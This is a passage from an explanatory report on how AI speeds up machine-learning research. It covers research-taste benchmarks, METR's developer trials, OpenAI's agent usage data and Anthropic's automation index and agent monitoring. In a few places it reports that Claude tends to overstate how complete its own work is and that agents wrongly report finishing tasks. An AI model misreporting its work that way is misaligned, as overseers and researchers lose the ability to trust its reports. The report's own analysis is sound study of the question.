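The multiplier has also risen much faster than the quality of the final results. It has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, while the final score relative to the expert's has doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. The rates can differ this much because progress on a task usually slows. Suppose the expert reaches 90 per cent of their final score in 20 hours and the rest in another 20. A model that ends at 90 per cent of the expert's score then has a multiplier of 0.5, while one that reaches 100 per cent in 20 hours and ends at 110 has a multiplier of 2. The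 second model's final score is 22 per cent higher, but its multiplier is four times as large.

For a laboratory short of experiment compute, the multiplier is the more useful figure. It is also partial evidence against the compute view, because better choices can substitute for more chips. More thinking also seems to help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, it began to predict numerical results and to list conditions for stopping a run. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38 and it cost 53 per cent more, but the interval, 0.86 to 2.18, is consistent with no gain.

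A model that could reliably predict results could skip some experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn tested models' predictions on 1,173 experiments from the TasteVal runs. The best models had closed half the gap between the error of a naive guess, which repeats the previous score, and the error that random variation makes unavoidable. On the current trend, models would close 90 per cent of the gap by about October 2030.

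The experts were still better at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest people first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, which is the weakness that produces false improvements in an unattended loop.

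Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. Most of the 540 final submissions from 18 models either tuned a known recipe or combined known components, and none contained a newly invented component. They also found none in about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. But the experts' submissions contained none either, so the tasks may reward invention too little to show who is capable of it.

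TasteVal leaves out the choice of problem, teamwork, and experiments too large for one GPU, and its scores are quick to compute and have little noise. To see how much a clear score helps, Jaffe and Sherburn made "messy" versions of four tasks, where the Researcher knew there was a hidden score but not how it worked. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with only four tasks the drop isn't statistically significant. The experts had worked with the clear score, so 0.54 probably understates how well the model would do against experts who didn't know the scoring either.

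### Judging proposals before anyone tests them

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models make an earlier decision, choosing between research proposals that nobody has yet carried out. A model reads two proposals for AI safety research and picks the better one, and its score is how often it agrees with experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5, the best model in the August test, agreed on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people.

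The result is less decisive than it may appear. Fable 5's 60 per cent is about 55 of 92 pairs, while random guessing would get 46 right on average, with a standard deviation of almost 5. Fable 5 was a little under two standard deviations better than guessing, and most other models were closer to chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were at the frontier on general tests of agents.

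The human figure also needs careful interpretation, because the benchmark consists of the cases on which experts find it easiest to agree. Four researchers first scored each set of proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Estimated agreement between researchers was only 53 per cent before discussion. It rose to 68 per cent for judgements made after discussion and with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which raised agreement to 77 per cent.

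A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor Fable 5 had enough time to form a considered opinion, since people spent roughly 10 minutes per proposal and Fable 5 used few tokens and no web search. Effort did affect the model's score, which was only 48 per cent at its low-effort setting. Fable 5 did better when the two proposals answered different research questions, agreeing with the researchers on 69 per cent of 74 pairs.

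Low agreement between experts weakens one form of the judgement view. If two experienced researchers often disagree about which proposal is better, a laboratory can't be sure that its own choices are much better than a model's. Peer reviewers also disagree. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent some papers to two committees, and the results imply that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been run again, according to Kirgis and colleagues. Unreliable human judgement can still be the slow step, and it may even add cycles.

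### Short budgets and long ones

Whether agents look better than people also depends on how long both have to work. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) showed this with seven machine-learning engineering tasks and 61 human experts. With 2 hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With 8 hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agents.

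The 32 hours cover several attempts, and only the best counts, so nobody worked on one solution for that long. The models are also more than two years old. The pattern still makes sense, because agents produced and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as people, which matters most when time is short, while people gained more from additional time. Wijk and colleagues noted that their tasks had clearer goals and shorter feedback loops than real research engineering, which probably favoured the agents.

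In July 2026 METR turned this pattern into a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which a person and an agent would each improve a result by the same amount. The agent does better on smaller budgets and the person on larger ones. The budget includes wages, AI use and experiment compute.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. It interviewed two frequent contributors, who thought each further 1 per cent improvement took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. It then spent more than $10,000 running agents that started from a record of 85.56 seconds, and estimated their horizons at between zero and $3,000. A person would gain about 1.2 per cent for $3,000, so even the best agent fell behind people on improvements much larger than that.

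GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but when METR timed their final programs again, it found no improvement over the starting point. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains. Even for the best models, METR judged only about 70 per cent of the changes good enough for the contest's maintainer to accept, so a person still had to identify the unacceptable ones.

A possible explanation is that agents find only certain kinds of improvement. They quickly find the ones they can, and spending more money after that adds little, whereas people can go on to harder ideas. Running the agent twice doesn't double the gain either, because the second run finds many of the same improvements.

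In METR's earlier study of the same contest, from April 2026, a researcher used Claude Code to help classify all 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026 by the kind of idea behind them. Training time fell over that period from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Shallow and moderate ideas, from tuning a setting to adapting a known method with some expertise, account for a factor of 21. Since speedups multiply, deeper ideas account for a factor of only about 1.5.

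Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6. These figures count against the view that originality limits progress, since agents don't need deep insight to do much of the borrowing and adapting. However, the records leave out failed attempts, so they don't show how much judgement went into picking the right idea to borrow. The figures also understate the value of the contest's best inventions, such as the optimiser Muon, which developers later used to train much larger models.

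AI agents shared credit with people for four of the 77 records. All four were shallow or moderate, but so were many recent human records, and four cases are too few for a comparison. One agent succeeded at checking, which is supposed to remain human work, when it discovered that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting for months. No human contributor had noticed.

### Why the tests disagree

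Claude Opus 4.8 took part in both the shadow evaluations and TasteVal, so a difference in models can't explain their conflicting results. As a Researcher in TasteVal, it scored 0.84, close to the best human expert. When it also had to write the code, as it did in the shadow evaluations, it scored a statistically indistinguishable 0.80. But in the shadow evaluations, its papers received 2 and 1 out of 6 from the authors whose work it shadowed.

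The tasks differ in what the model has to work out for itself.

| Test | What the model receives | Feedback during the work | Standard of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow evaluations | A research question | AI reviews in prose | The original authors' grades |
| TasteVal | A goal and a scoring rule | A score for each submission | GPU time needed to match the best expert |
| TASTE | Two written proposals | None | Experts' preferences |
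| RE-Bench | A goal and a starting solution | A score on request | Experts' scores in the same time |
| NanoGPT runs | A fast program and a target loss | Training time and loss | Human gains for the same money |

In TasteVal, a poor idea produces a worse score, and the model can return to its best earlier version. In the shadow evaluations, a negative result could mean that the idea was wrong or that the test was too small, and the agent had to decide which. It received plenty of feedback, but the feedback was in prose, and the agent had to judge how much weight to give it. The lower scores on TasteVal's messy tasks are weak evidence that models do worse when feedback is harder to interpret.

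The human standard also differs between studies. TasteVal's experts were given a new problem and at most five days, while the authors in the shadow evaluations had spent months on theirs. People gained more than agents from extra time in RE-Bench and the NanoGPT runs. If the same is true here, an agent will look worse against people on the longer project, even if its abilities haven't changed. TASTE scores models on agreement with experts, so a model could pick proposals that would work and still score badly. Nobody has carried out all the proposals to find out whether this happens.

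The balance in a laboratory depends on how much of its research has a score that people trust. In the web filter project, researchers can use the loss on unseen text to choose the next threshold, and based on TasteVal, a current model might choose it more efficiently than a researcher would. Deciding whether to use this month's compute for filtering, or whether a gain in a small model will carry over to a large one, is more like the shadow evaluations.

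Models may also take over some of the work of building evaluations. In TasteVal's messy tasks, both models that Jaffe and Sherburn tried made their own evaluation sets in almost every run. The older model, Opus 4.5, mostly made them by setting aside part of its training data, and these sets often predicted the hidden test score poorly. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that matched its guess about what the hidden test contained.

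## Whether assistants shorten individual programming tasks

The calculations for the ten-day research cycle assumed that an assistant makes coding two, five or ten times faster. Randomised trials can test that assumption. Researchers randomly choose who may use AI, or on which tasks, so a large difference in working time is probably due to the AI rather than to the kind of people who usually choose it or the kind of tasks they use it for.

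Results so far range from large time savings to a slowdown. Much of the variation seems to come from the type of task and how well the programmers knew the code.

### Early trials

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked developers to write a simple web server in JavaScript. Those who had GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types, finished 55.8 per cent faster than those without it.

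Google chose a task closer to its engineers' daily work. In the summer of 2024, 96 engineers each added a logging service to unfamiliar code spread over ten files. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) estimated in *How much does AI impact development speed* that three AI features for completing and editing code cut the time by about 21 per cent, though the confidence interval was wide.

Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company tested Copilot on ordinary work by giving a random subset of developers access before the rest. Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined the three experiments, which covered 4,867 developers, in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* and found that access raised completed tasks by 26 per cent. The standard error of 10.3 percentage points implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 6 to 46 per cent. Less experienced developers gained more,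 according to MIT Sloan.

The Google and Copilot estimates are closer than they look, because completing 26 per cent more tasks in the same hours means spending 21 per cent less time on each. But the Copilot experiments counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, and a developer can raise that count by splitting the same work into more of them.

### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

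In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a METR study, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested how AI affected 16 experienced open-source developers who knew their code very well, having contributed to their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged more than 1.1 million lines of code. They included two widely used machine-learning libraries, scikit-learn and Hugging Face Transformers (Becker, 2025, *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*). Maintaining such a library is among the work closest to machine-learning research in any of these trials, although it falls outside the research loop itself.

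Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each task. Because developers defined each task before the flip, they couldn't make AI look better by defining easier or smaller tasks when it was allowed.

When AI was allowed on a task, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, along with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Developers usually recorded their screens and reported the hours they spent on each task, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for.

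The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Becker and colleagues measured the effect as:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

**Tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI**, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The raw averages differed by 34 per cent, but judging by the developers' own forecasts, the AI group had received slightly harder tasks by chance, and the 19 per cent figure corrects for this. If coding in the ten-day research cycle slowed by the same proportion, it would take 4.8 days instead of 4.

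Developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, although it had actually increased it. Experts in economics and machine learning predicted cuts of 39 and 38 per cent respectively. The developers could still tell long tasks from short ones, since their predicted times had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

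To find out where the time went, METR labelled screen recordings of the developers' work in segments of about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more on prompting, waiting, reviewing AI output and doing nothing visible. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9 per cent of their time, and waiting for it took 4 per cent. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions.

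Becker and colleagues considered 20 possible causes and found evidence for five:

- Developers were too optimistic about AI and kept using it where it didn't help.
- They knew the code so well that they had little need for help.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI's output was unreliable.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

These causes can reinforce one another. Suppose a maintainer already knows what to change and needs 20 minutes to type and test it. If explaining the change to an AI takes 8 minutes, waiting takes 2, and checking and repairing the output takes 14, the job takes 24 minutes. A newcomer might have spent an hour finding the right files first, so an AI that finds them in five minutes saves far more time than it adds. This would explain why Google's engineers saved time on unfamiliar code and METR's developers lost time on their own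 code. Peng and colleagues' web server was even easier for an AI because it was a common kind of program and didn't have to fit into existing code.

Becker suggests that a tool might need to be right 95 to 99 per cent of the time before developers could accept its output without much checking, though this is his guess and the trial did not measure it. He also points out that tasks depend on each other. If an AI does one task quickly, but the person needs to know how it was done to do the next, working that out can use up the time saved. Researchers face the same problem when they have to interpret the result of an experiment that an agent wrote.

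Some features of the trial could have distorted the result. METR paid developers $150 an hour, which might have weakened their incentive to finish quickly, although Becker saw no convincing sign of this in the recordings. Developers may also have used AI more than usual because they were in a study, or used it less skilfully than they could have. Sixteen developers are too few to separate the possible causes reliably.

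The slowdown was measured among experts using the tools of February to June 2025 on code they knew well. Becker and colleagues thought their results were consistent with large gains from the same tools on small new projects. They also had early evidence that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet without human help could often write the core of a change to the projects in the study, but left out tests, documentation or the required formatting.

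### The follow-up, and why METR changed the design

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial didn't give a reliable answer. Ten of the original developers returned, and 47 others joined from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. The data covers more than 800 tasks.

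| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 original developers, early 2025 | 19 per cent more | 2 to 39 per cent more |
| 10 returning developers, from August 2025 | 18 per cent less | 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | 4 per cent less | 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more |

Both later intervals include zero, and the intervals in the first two rows overlap, so the estimates alone don't prove that AI had begun to save time. METR (2026) thinks it probably had, and that it saved more time than estimated, because of what was missing from the data.

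Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another finished none of the tasks assigned by coin flip to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

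Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 2 hours by hand, and AI halves the time for four of them but doesn't affect the rest. AI then saves 4 of 20 hours, or 20 per cent. If the developer withholds two of those four tasks from the trial, the measured saving falls to 12.5 per cent. If the developer withholds all four, it falls to zero.

The bias will grow as tools improve, since fewer people will agree to work without them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable", but concludes that recent models materially speed developers up. METR is considering shorter and more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, and trials in which everyone does the same task. It could also randomise developers instead of tasks. That would stop developers from choosing tasks according to whether AI was likely to help, but those who dislike working without AI would be even less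 willing to join.

### Felt speed and measured speed

Because such trials are hard to run, much of the recent evidence comes from asking people how much faster they work. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question.

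METR's staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had given at least two answers of 10 times or more. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample isn't representative.

Subtracting the roughly 40-point error found in the 2025 trial would not reliably correct such answers. METR knows of no other study that collected both self-reports and measured times from the same people, and the error may differ with coding agents. Nate Rush, a co-author of the trial, said in an interview for Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster* that the study doesn't fully explain the error. One possible cause is that people judge time partly by effort, since some developers in the trial said that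 working with AI was less tiring.

### Newer trials and the gap in machine-learning research

One trial suggests that a faster first task can leave people less prepared for the next one. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. They compared an agent that edited the students' code directly with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so that students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

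Students who used the agent finished the first task faster and more accurately, but scored much lower on questions about their own code. Everyone then had 20 minutes to add features with only the chatbot. The agent group did slightly better, but only because it started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse. Students who pasted in prompts and accepted edits automatically tended to understand their code least.

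This matters for a research loop, where someone has to understand an experiment well enough to design the next one. However, the participants were students, the model was GPT-4.1, which is now old, and the comparison was with a limited chatbot rather than no AI. The trial therefore can't show how much time a current agent would save a professional.

There seems to be no published randomised trial of coding assistants in machine-learning research. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) describes the lack of controlled evaluation of AI-assisted research as a gap to fill, and cites Peng and colleagues' web-server result and a study of customer support to give a sense of scale. For programming in general, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed the literature in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* and concluded that assistants can support productivity, but that the evidence doesn't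 yet justify a simple conclusion for every context.

### Clock time and effort

Turnaround time is elapsed time, but many studies measure human effort, and an agent can change the two by very different amounts. Suppose an experiment script takes 4 hours to write by hand. With an agent, the researcher spends 20 minutes on instructions and checks, and the script is ready after 3 hours. Effort falls by a factor of 12, but turnaround is only 1.33 times as fast.

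METR's 2025 trial measured effort as the hours developers reported working on each task, excluding days spent waiting for a reviewer. METR (2026) used a narrower measure. It analysed 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026, and counted only ten-minute periods in which the person typed something. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI.

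The estimated time saving ranged from a factor of about 1.5 for one person to 13 for another. METR treats these figures as soft upper limits on the real gain in productivity. In most of the 34 cases METR checked, the model estimated a longer time without AI than a person did.

### Several agents at once

Timing each task separately can make a useful agent look slow. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand and 90 minutes with an agent, but the agent needs its user's attention for only 30 of those minutes. A trial that times one task would show a 50 per cent slowdown. But if the user runs three agents at once, three tasks take 90 minutes instead of the 180 they would take by hand, so throughput doubles.

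Self-reported hours also become hard to interpret. Someone who works on the three tasks at once for 90 minutes, and reports 90 minutes for each, has reported 4.5 hours of work. Developers in METR's follow-up said they had this difficulty because they often did something else while an agent worked.

In the transcript study, the person with the largest time saving ran at least 2.3 main agents at once on average, compared with 1.05 to 1.5 for the other six. One person is too few to establish that running more agents caused the saving, but METR concluded that its trials may have understated AI's effect by handling tasks one at a time. In research, any gain from running agents in parallel applies only to independent experiments.

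### Tasks that people would otherwise have skipped

AI also changes which tasks people choose, which makes "how much faster" ambiguous. METR (2026) distinguishes the speedup on old tasks, which people would have done without AI, from the speedup on new tasks, which they choose once they have it. If people divide their time sensibly, the gain in value lies between the two:

speedup on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ speedup on new tasks

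In one of METR's examples, an engineer divides an 8-hour day equally between writing documents, which take 1 hour each, and pull requests, which take 5 hours each. The engineer produces 4 documents and 0.8 of a pull request a day. AI then cuts the time for a pull request to 1 hour, so the engineer produces 4 of each a day.

| Measure | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 8 hours of work now takes 4.8 | 1.67 times |
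| Value, if it equals √(documents × pull requests) | √16 / √3.2 | 2.24 times |
| New tasks | Today's 8 hours of work would have taken 24 | 3 times |

Someone who spends 4 hours coding with an assistant at 4 times their old speed and 4 hours in meetings appears to be 2.5 times as productive. But if their original day was also half coding and half meetings, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of only 1.6, because the old 8-hour day's work now takes 5 hours. The figures of 4, 2.5 and 1.6 all describe the same person using the same tool. The transcript study measured new tasks, so its estimate tends towards the highest of the three.

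METR calls a job that someone does only because AI has made it easy a "Cadillac task". An elaborate dashboard for a small dataset might be one. One METR staff member reviewed eight pull requests from the transcript study and found that they wouldn't have done 3.5 of them without AI. Those 3.5 made up about 47 per cent of the estimated time that the staff member's tasks would have taken without AI.

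Usage records can't separate these tasks from the rest. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code*, followed 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains for five weeks. When an engineer's token use with coding agents doubled, the engineer saved only about 10 per cent more code changes that week. The extra use might have been wasted, or might have gone into analysis and planning that never became code.

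### What a trial of machine-learning research would need

A useful trial would time a whole round of the research loop, from choosing a question to getting a result the team can act on. It would record clock time, human hours and GPU hours separately. Researchers would write down their questions, and what would count as an answer, before learning whether they could use AI.

Each group would also need its own fixed share of the chips. If both groups shared a queue and the AI group submitted 50 per cent more jobs, the other group would wait longer, and the trial would exaggerate the benefit of AI.

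The trial would need to measure correctness as well as speed, because a quick experiment can give a wrong answer. Reviewers who didn't know which group had done the work could check the code and repeat a sample of runs with new random seeds. A second round, like the one in Balepur and colleagues' trial, could test whether researchers understood the first experiment well enough to build on it.

Few researchers would now give up AI for months. A laboratory could instead give a random half of its staff early access to a new agent, much as the companies in the Copilot experiments did. This would measure the gain over the previous tool rather than over no AI, but persuading people to take part should be much easier.

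The number of experiments needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a standard approximation is:

n = 2 × (2.8σ / ln r)²

Here n is the number of experiments in each group, r is the speedup, and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of turnaround time. If σ is 0.8, meaning turnaround often varies by a factor of about two, a trial needs about 21 experiments per group to detect a doubling of speed and about 202 per group to detect a 20 per cent cut in turnaround. With ten-day experiments and 40 researchers who each run one at a time, the larger trial would last about 100 days, or longer if results from the same researcher tend to be similar.

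## What has changed in research work inside the laboratories

Without a trial of this kind, most evidence about AI's effect on frontier research comes from the laboratories' own records. These cover real research tasks on private code, which outside trials can't access. But the companies choose what to publish, and Toner and colleagues warn that knowledge of the subject depends almost entirely on incomplete information that companies release voluntarily.

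### How much agents run

OpenAI counts agent use in agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of continuous running. Until June 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than people worked. By mid-August, OpenAI was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. In October the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, up from 0.5 in May. If researchers work five days a week, that is about 8 per working day, more than double the mid-August figure.

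An average of 5.7 agent-workdays is 46 hours of running time, or about two agents working day and night. By mid-October, over two-thirds of researchers ran at least 4 agents at once at busy moments, and over 10 per cent ran at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's November figures. In OpenAI's September report, such counts included subagents, which are agents started by other agents.

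At the list prices outside customers pay, the median OpenAI researcher's daily AI use cost just over $600 in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. At the 90th percentile, the daily cost rose from just over $7,000 to $23,000. OpenAI's staff have less reason to economise than those customers. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

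Heavy use of agents doesn't necessarily mean much more finished work. The typical research employee's agent output rose 124-fold between December and August, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. Code per active contributor rose only several-fold compared with the years before 2025. The increases differ partly because the median researcher hardly used agents at the start of 2026 but was already writing code.

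### Agents at each step of the loop

OpenAI sorted its agents' output by the six phases of research work in Epoch AI's list, and output grew in every phase between January and August. The table combines these output figures with success rates from the November report, some of which come from TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. A success means the agent finished the task without human help.

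| Phase | What changed in 2026 | Tasks agents completed unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | High-level planning remained a tiny share of agent output | Not given |
| Design | Some researchers began to develop ideas with an agent | Not given |
| Build | Research and infrastructure code grew from an already high level | 43 per cent for research infrastructure, 29 per cent for training and evaluation environments, 25 per cent for code that serves models |
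| Run | Monitoring grew notably | 79 per cent for monitoring runs, 35 per cent for launching them |
| Analyse | Agent use grew | 58 per cent |
| Communicate | Agent use grew | 69 per cent |

People still make most of the decisions at the start of the loop. For its November report, OpenAI asked staff where the key ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they named, although models helped implement the ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

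One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). For both models, researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named.

These are recollections, and credit can be hard to assign, as in the second pretraining case. If an idea fails until someone fixes a detail, the fix may decide whether the team keeps the idea. Staff still thought they were better than agents at choosing promising directions and at judging code, data and scientific writing. One pretraining researcher had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long.

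In the build phase, low success rates can leave a person involved even when an agent does most of the typing. Suppose an experiment needs a new training environment, a launch and overnight monitoring. If success at each step were independent, an agent would complete all three unaided about 8 per cent of the time (0.29 × 0.35 × 0.79). The real figure may be higher, because an agent that understands a project well enough to build the environment is probably better able to launch the run.

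Experiments per active experimenter, which OpenAI has tracked since January 2025, reached a record high in August, while Codex use and compute were both growing. A team with 50% more compute can run 50% more experiments of the same size without any help from AI. Experiments may also have become smaller. In August, new security restrictions shifted some compute from the largest models to others, which could have raised the count.

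The figure also depends on the number of active experimenters, presumably people who ran at least one experiment in the period. If agents enable more people to run an occasional experiment, the average could fall even as the organisation's total rises.

Researchers at OpenAI also appear to need less help from one another. Several teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also post fewer requests in one of the main support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel to which those requests have moved.

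Asking an AI agent instead of a colleague probably shortens turnaround, because an experiment often can't continue until someone answers a question. A researcher who asks a colleague at 4 p.m. and gets an answer at 10 the next morning waits 18 hours, while an agent may answer in minutes. Agents succeeded on 72 per cent of technical questions, so they sometimes mislead researchers. But if a bad answer wastes two hours and a good one saves most of a day, researchers still save time on average by asking the agent first.

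Agents' work on analysis and communication also needs checking. TechRadar reports that some tasks they appear to have completed contain mistakes that take considerable effort to correct. Researchers told OpenAI that agents lack research judgement and produce "AI slop", which someone has to review closely before scaling up an experiment.

### How OpenAI counted successes

Agents' success rates on longer tasks roughly doubled or better between March and October 2026.

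| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 per cent | 46 per cent |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 per cent | 35 per cent |

For the September report, OpenAI used what it calls an agentic classifier, an AI agent that examined records of work sessions. OpenAI sorted the tasks by how long a person would probably need, though nobody timed a person doing them. It counted only tasks whose outcome the classifier could determine, and left out any point on its charts with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

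Leaving out uncertain outcomes could greatly distort the success rate. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 40 clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail, and 20 have no clear outcome. The reported success rate is 50 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent. Tasks with a clear outcome may also suit agents better, since a passing test provides both useful feedback for the agent and evidence of success for the classifier.

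In the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. The 35 per cent in the November report, by contrast, covers only tasks that agents completed alone. OpenAI also updated its method between the two reports, so the safest comparison is between months within the same report.

Even a two-minute intervention can delay a task overnight if the agent asks for it in the evening.

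OpenAI's overall success rates also depend on which tasks researchers delegate, as the company acknowledges. In a hypothetical case, agents succeed in 80 per cent of monitoring tasks and 20 per cent of coding tasks throughout. If monitoring grows from 5 per cent of the tasks in March to 43 per cent in October, the overall success rate rises from 23 to 46 per cent. This would reproduce the published rise for the shorter tasks without any improvement in the agents.

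OpenAI's data shows growth in monitoring, though a shift that large seems unlikely. The bias could also be in the opposite direction. As agents improve, researchers may give them vague or difficult problems as well as the routine parts of a job, and the measured success rate would then rise more slowly than the agents' ability. To separate the two effects, OpenAI could apply October's success rates for each kind of task to March's mix of tasks.

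### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) introduced the R&D Automation Index, a prototype measure of how much of the whole research process AI carries out. It uses Epoch AI's automation scale from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", a person mainly supervises.

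In August, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Over 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached level 5, where AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution without a person.

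Claude rates how far AI has automated Anthropic's work using the company's own records, including messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. Claude can cover far more material than people could read, but the records are incomplete. A researcher may spend a morning working out why a result looks wrong and write one line about it, while an AI agent may post a long account of a simple job.

Claude may also give too much credit when it rates Claude's work, because it tends to exaggerate how complete its own work is. If the rater believes an agent that wrongly reports finishing a task, the index will overstate automation. A constant error of this kind would affect the level more than the trend, but a different rater model or fuller records in August than in February could also distort the trend.

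According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-made work is risky and that there is no standard method. It plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access to its internal systems and data so they can monitor measurements like this one.

Even a perfectly accurate index would not measure speed. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively useless measure because AI changes what work a company does. Suppose a team does 100 hours of work by hand, and Claude builds extra dashboards and runs extra checks that would have taken people 35 hours. Claude now leads 35 of 135 hours, or 26 per cent of the work, but the team's original projects take as long as before.

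At the other extreme, Claude might lead 26 hours of work that the team would otherwise have had to do. If supervision took no time, the team would finish its 100 hours of work in 74, a 1.35-fold speedup in human effort. Help with the other tasks would add to this. The index can't distinguish between the two cases, and the truth is probably a mixture.

Anthropic's count of agents has a similar limitation. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August, and people can read only a tiny part of what these agents do. An automated system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of the most serious cases to people. It looks for misbehaviour rather than weak experiments, so researchers still have to check the science.

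### Code output per engineer

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's code output per engineer was 8 times its 2021–2024 level. In the third quarter, according to the company's October securities filing, it was over 45 times its 2024 level. The two figures are so far apart that they probably don't measure the same thing.

The different baselines don't explain the gap. Engineers probably wrote more code in 2024 than in an average year from 2021 to 2024, because coding assistants were already spreading, so 45 times the 2024 level would be even more than 45 times the average. For both figures to match the same output, engineers in 2024 would have had to write less than a fifth of the four-year average.

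Either output per engineer grew more than fivefold in about three months, or Anthropic changed what it counted. For example, one figure might describe a typical engineer and the other an average raised by a few heavy users. Very fast growth is also possible, since the median OpenAI researcher's spending on agents rose fourfold between mid-August and October.

The share of code that AI writes is another measure. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives 80 per cent for Anthropic's June report, while The Decoder puts it at over 90 per cent. If engineers write as much by hand as they used to, the share and the growth in output have a simple relationship:

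total output = old output / (1 − AI's share)

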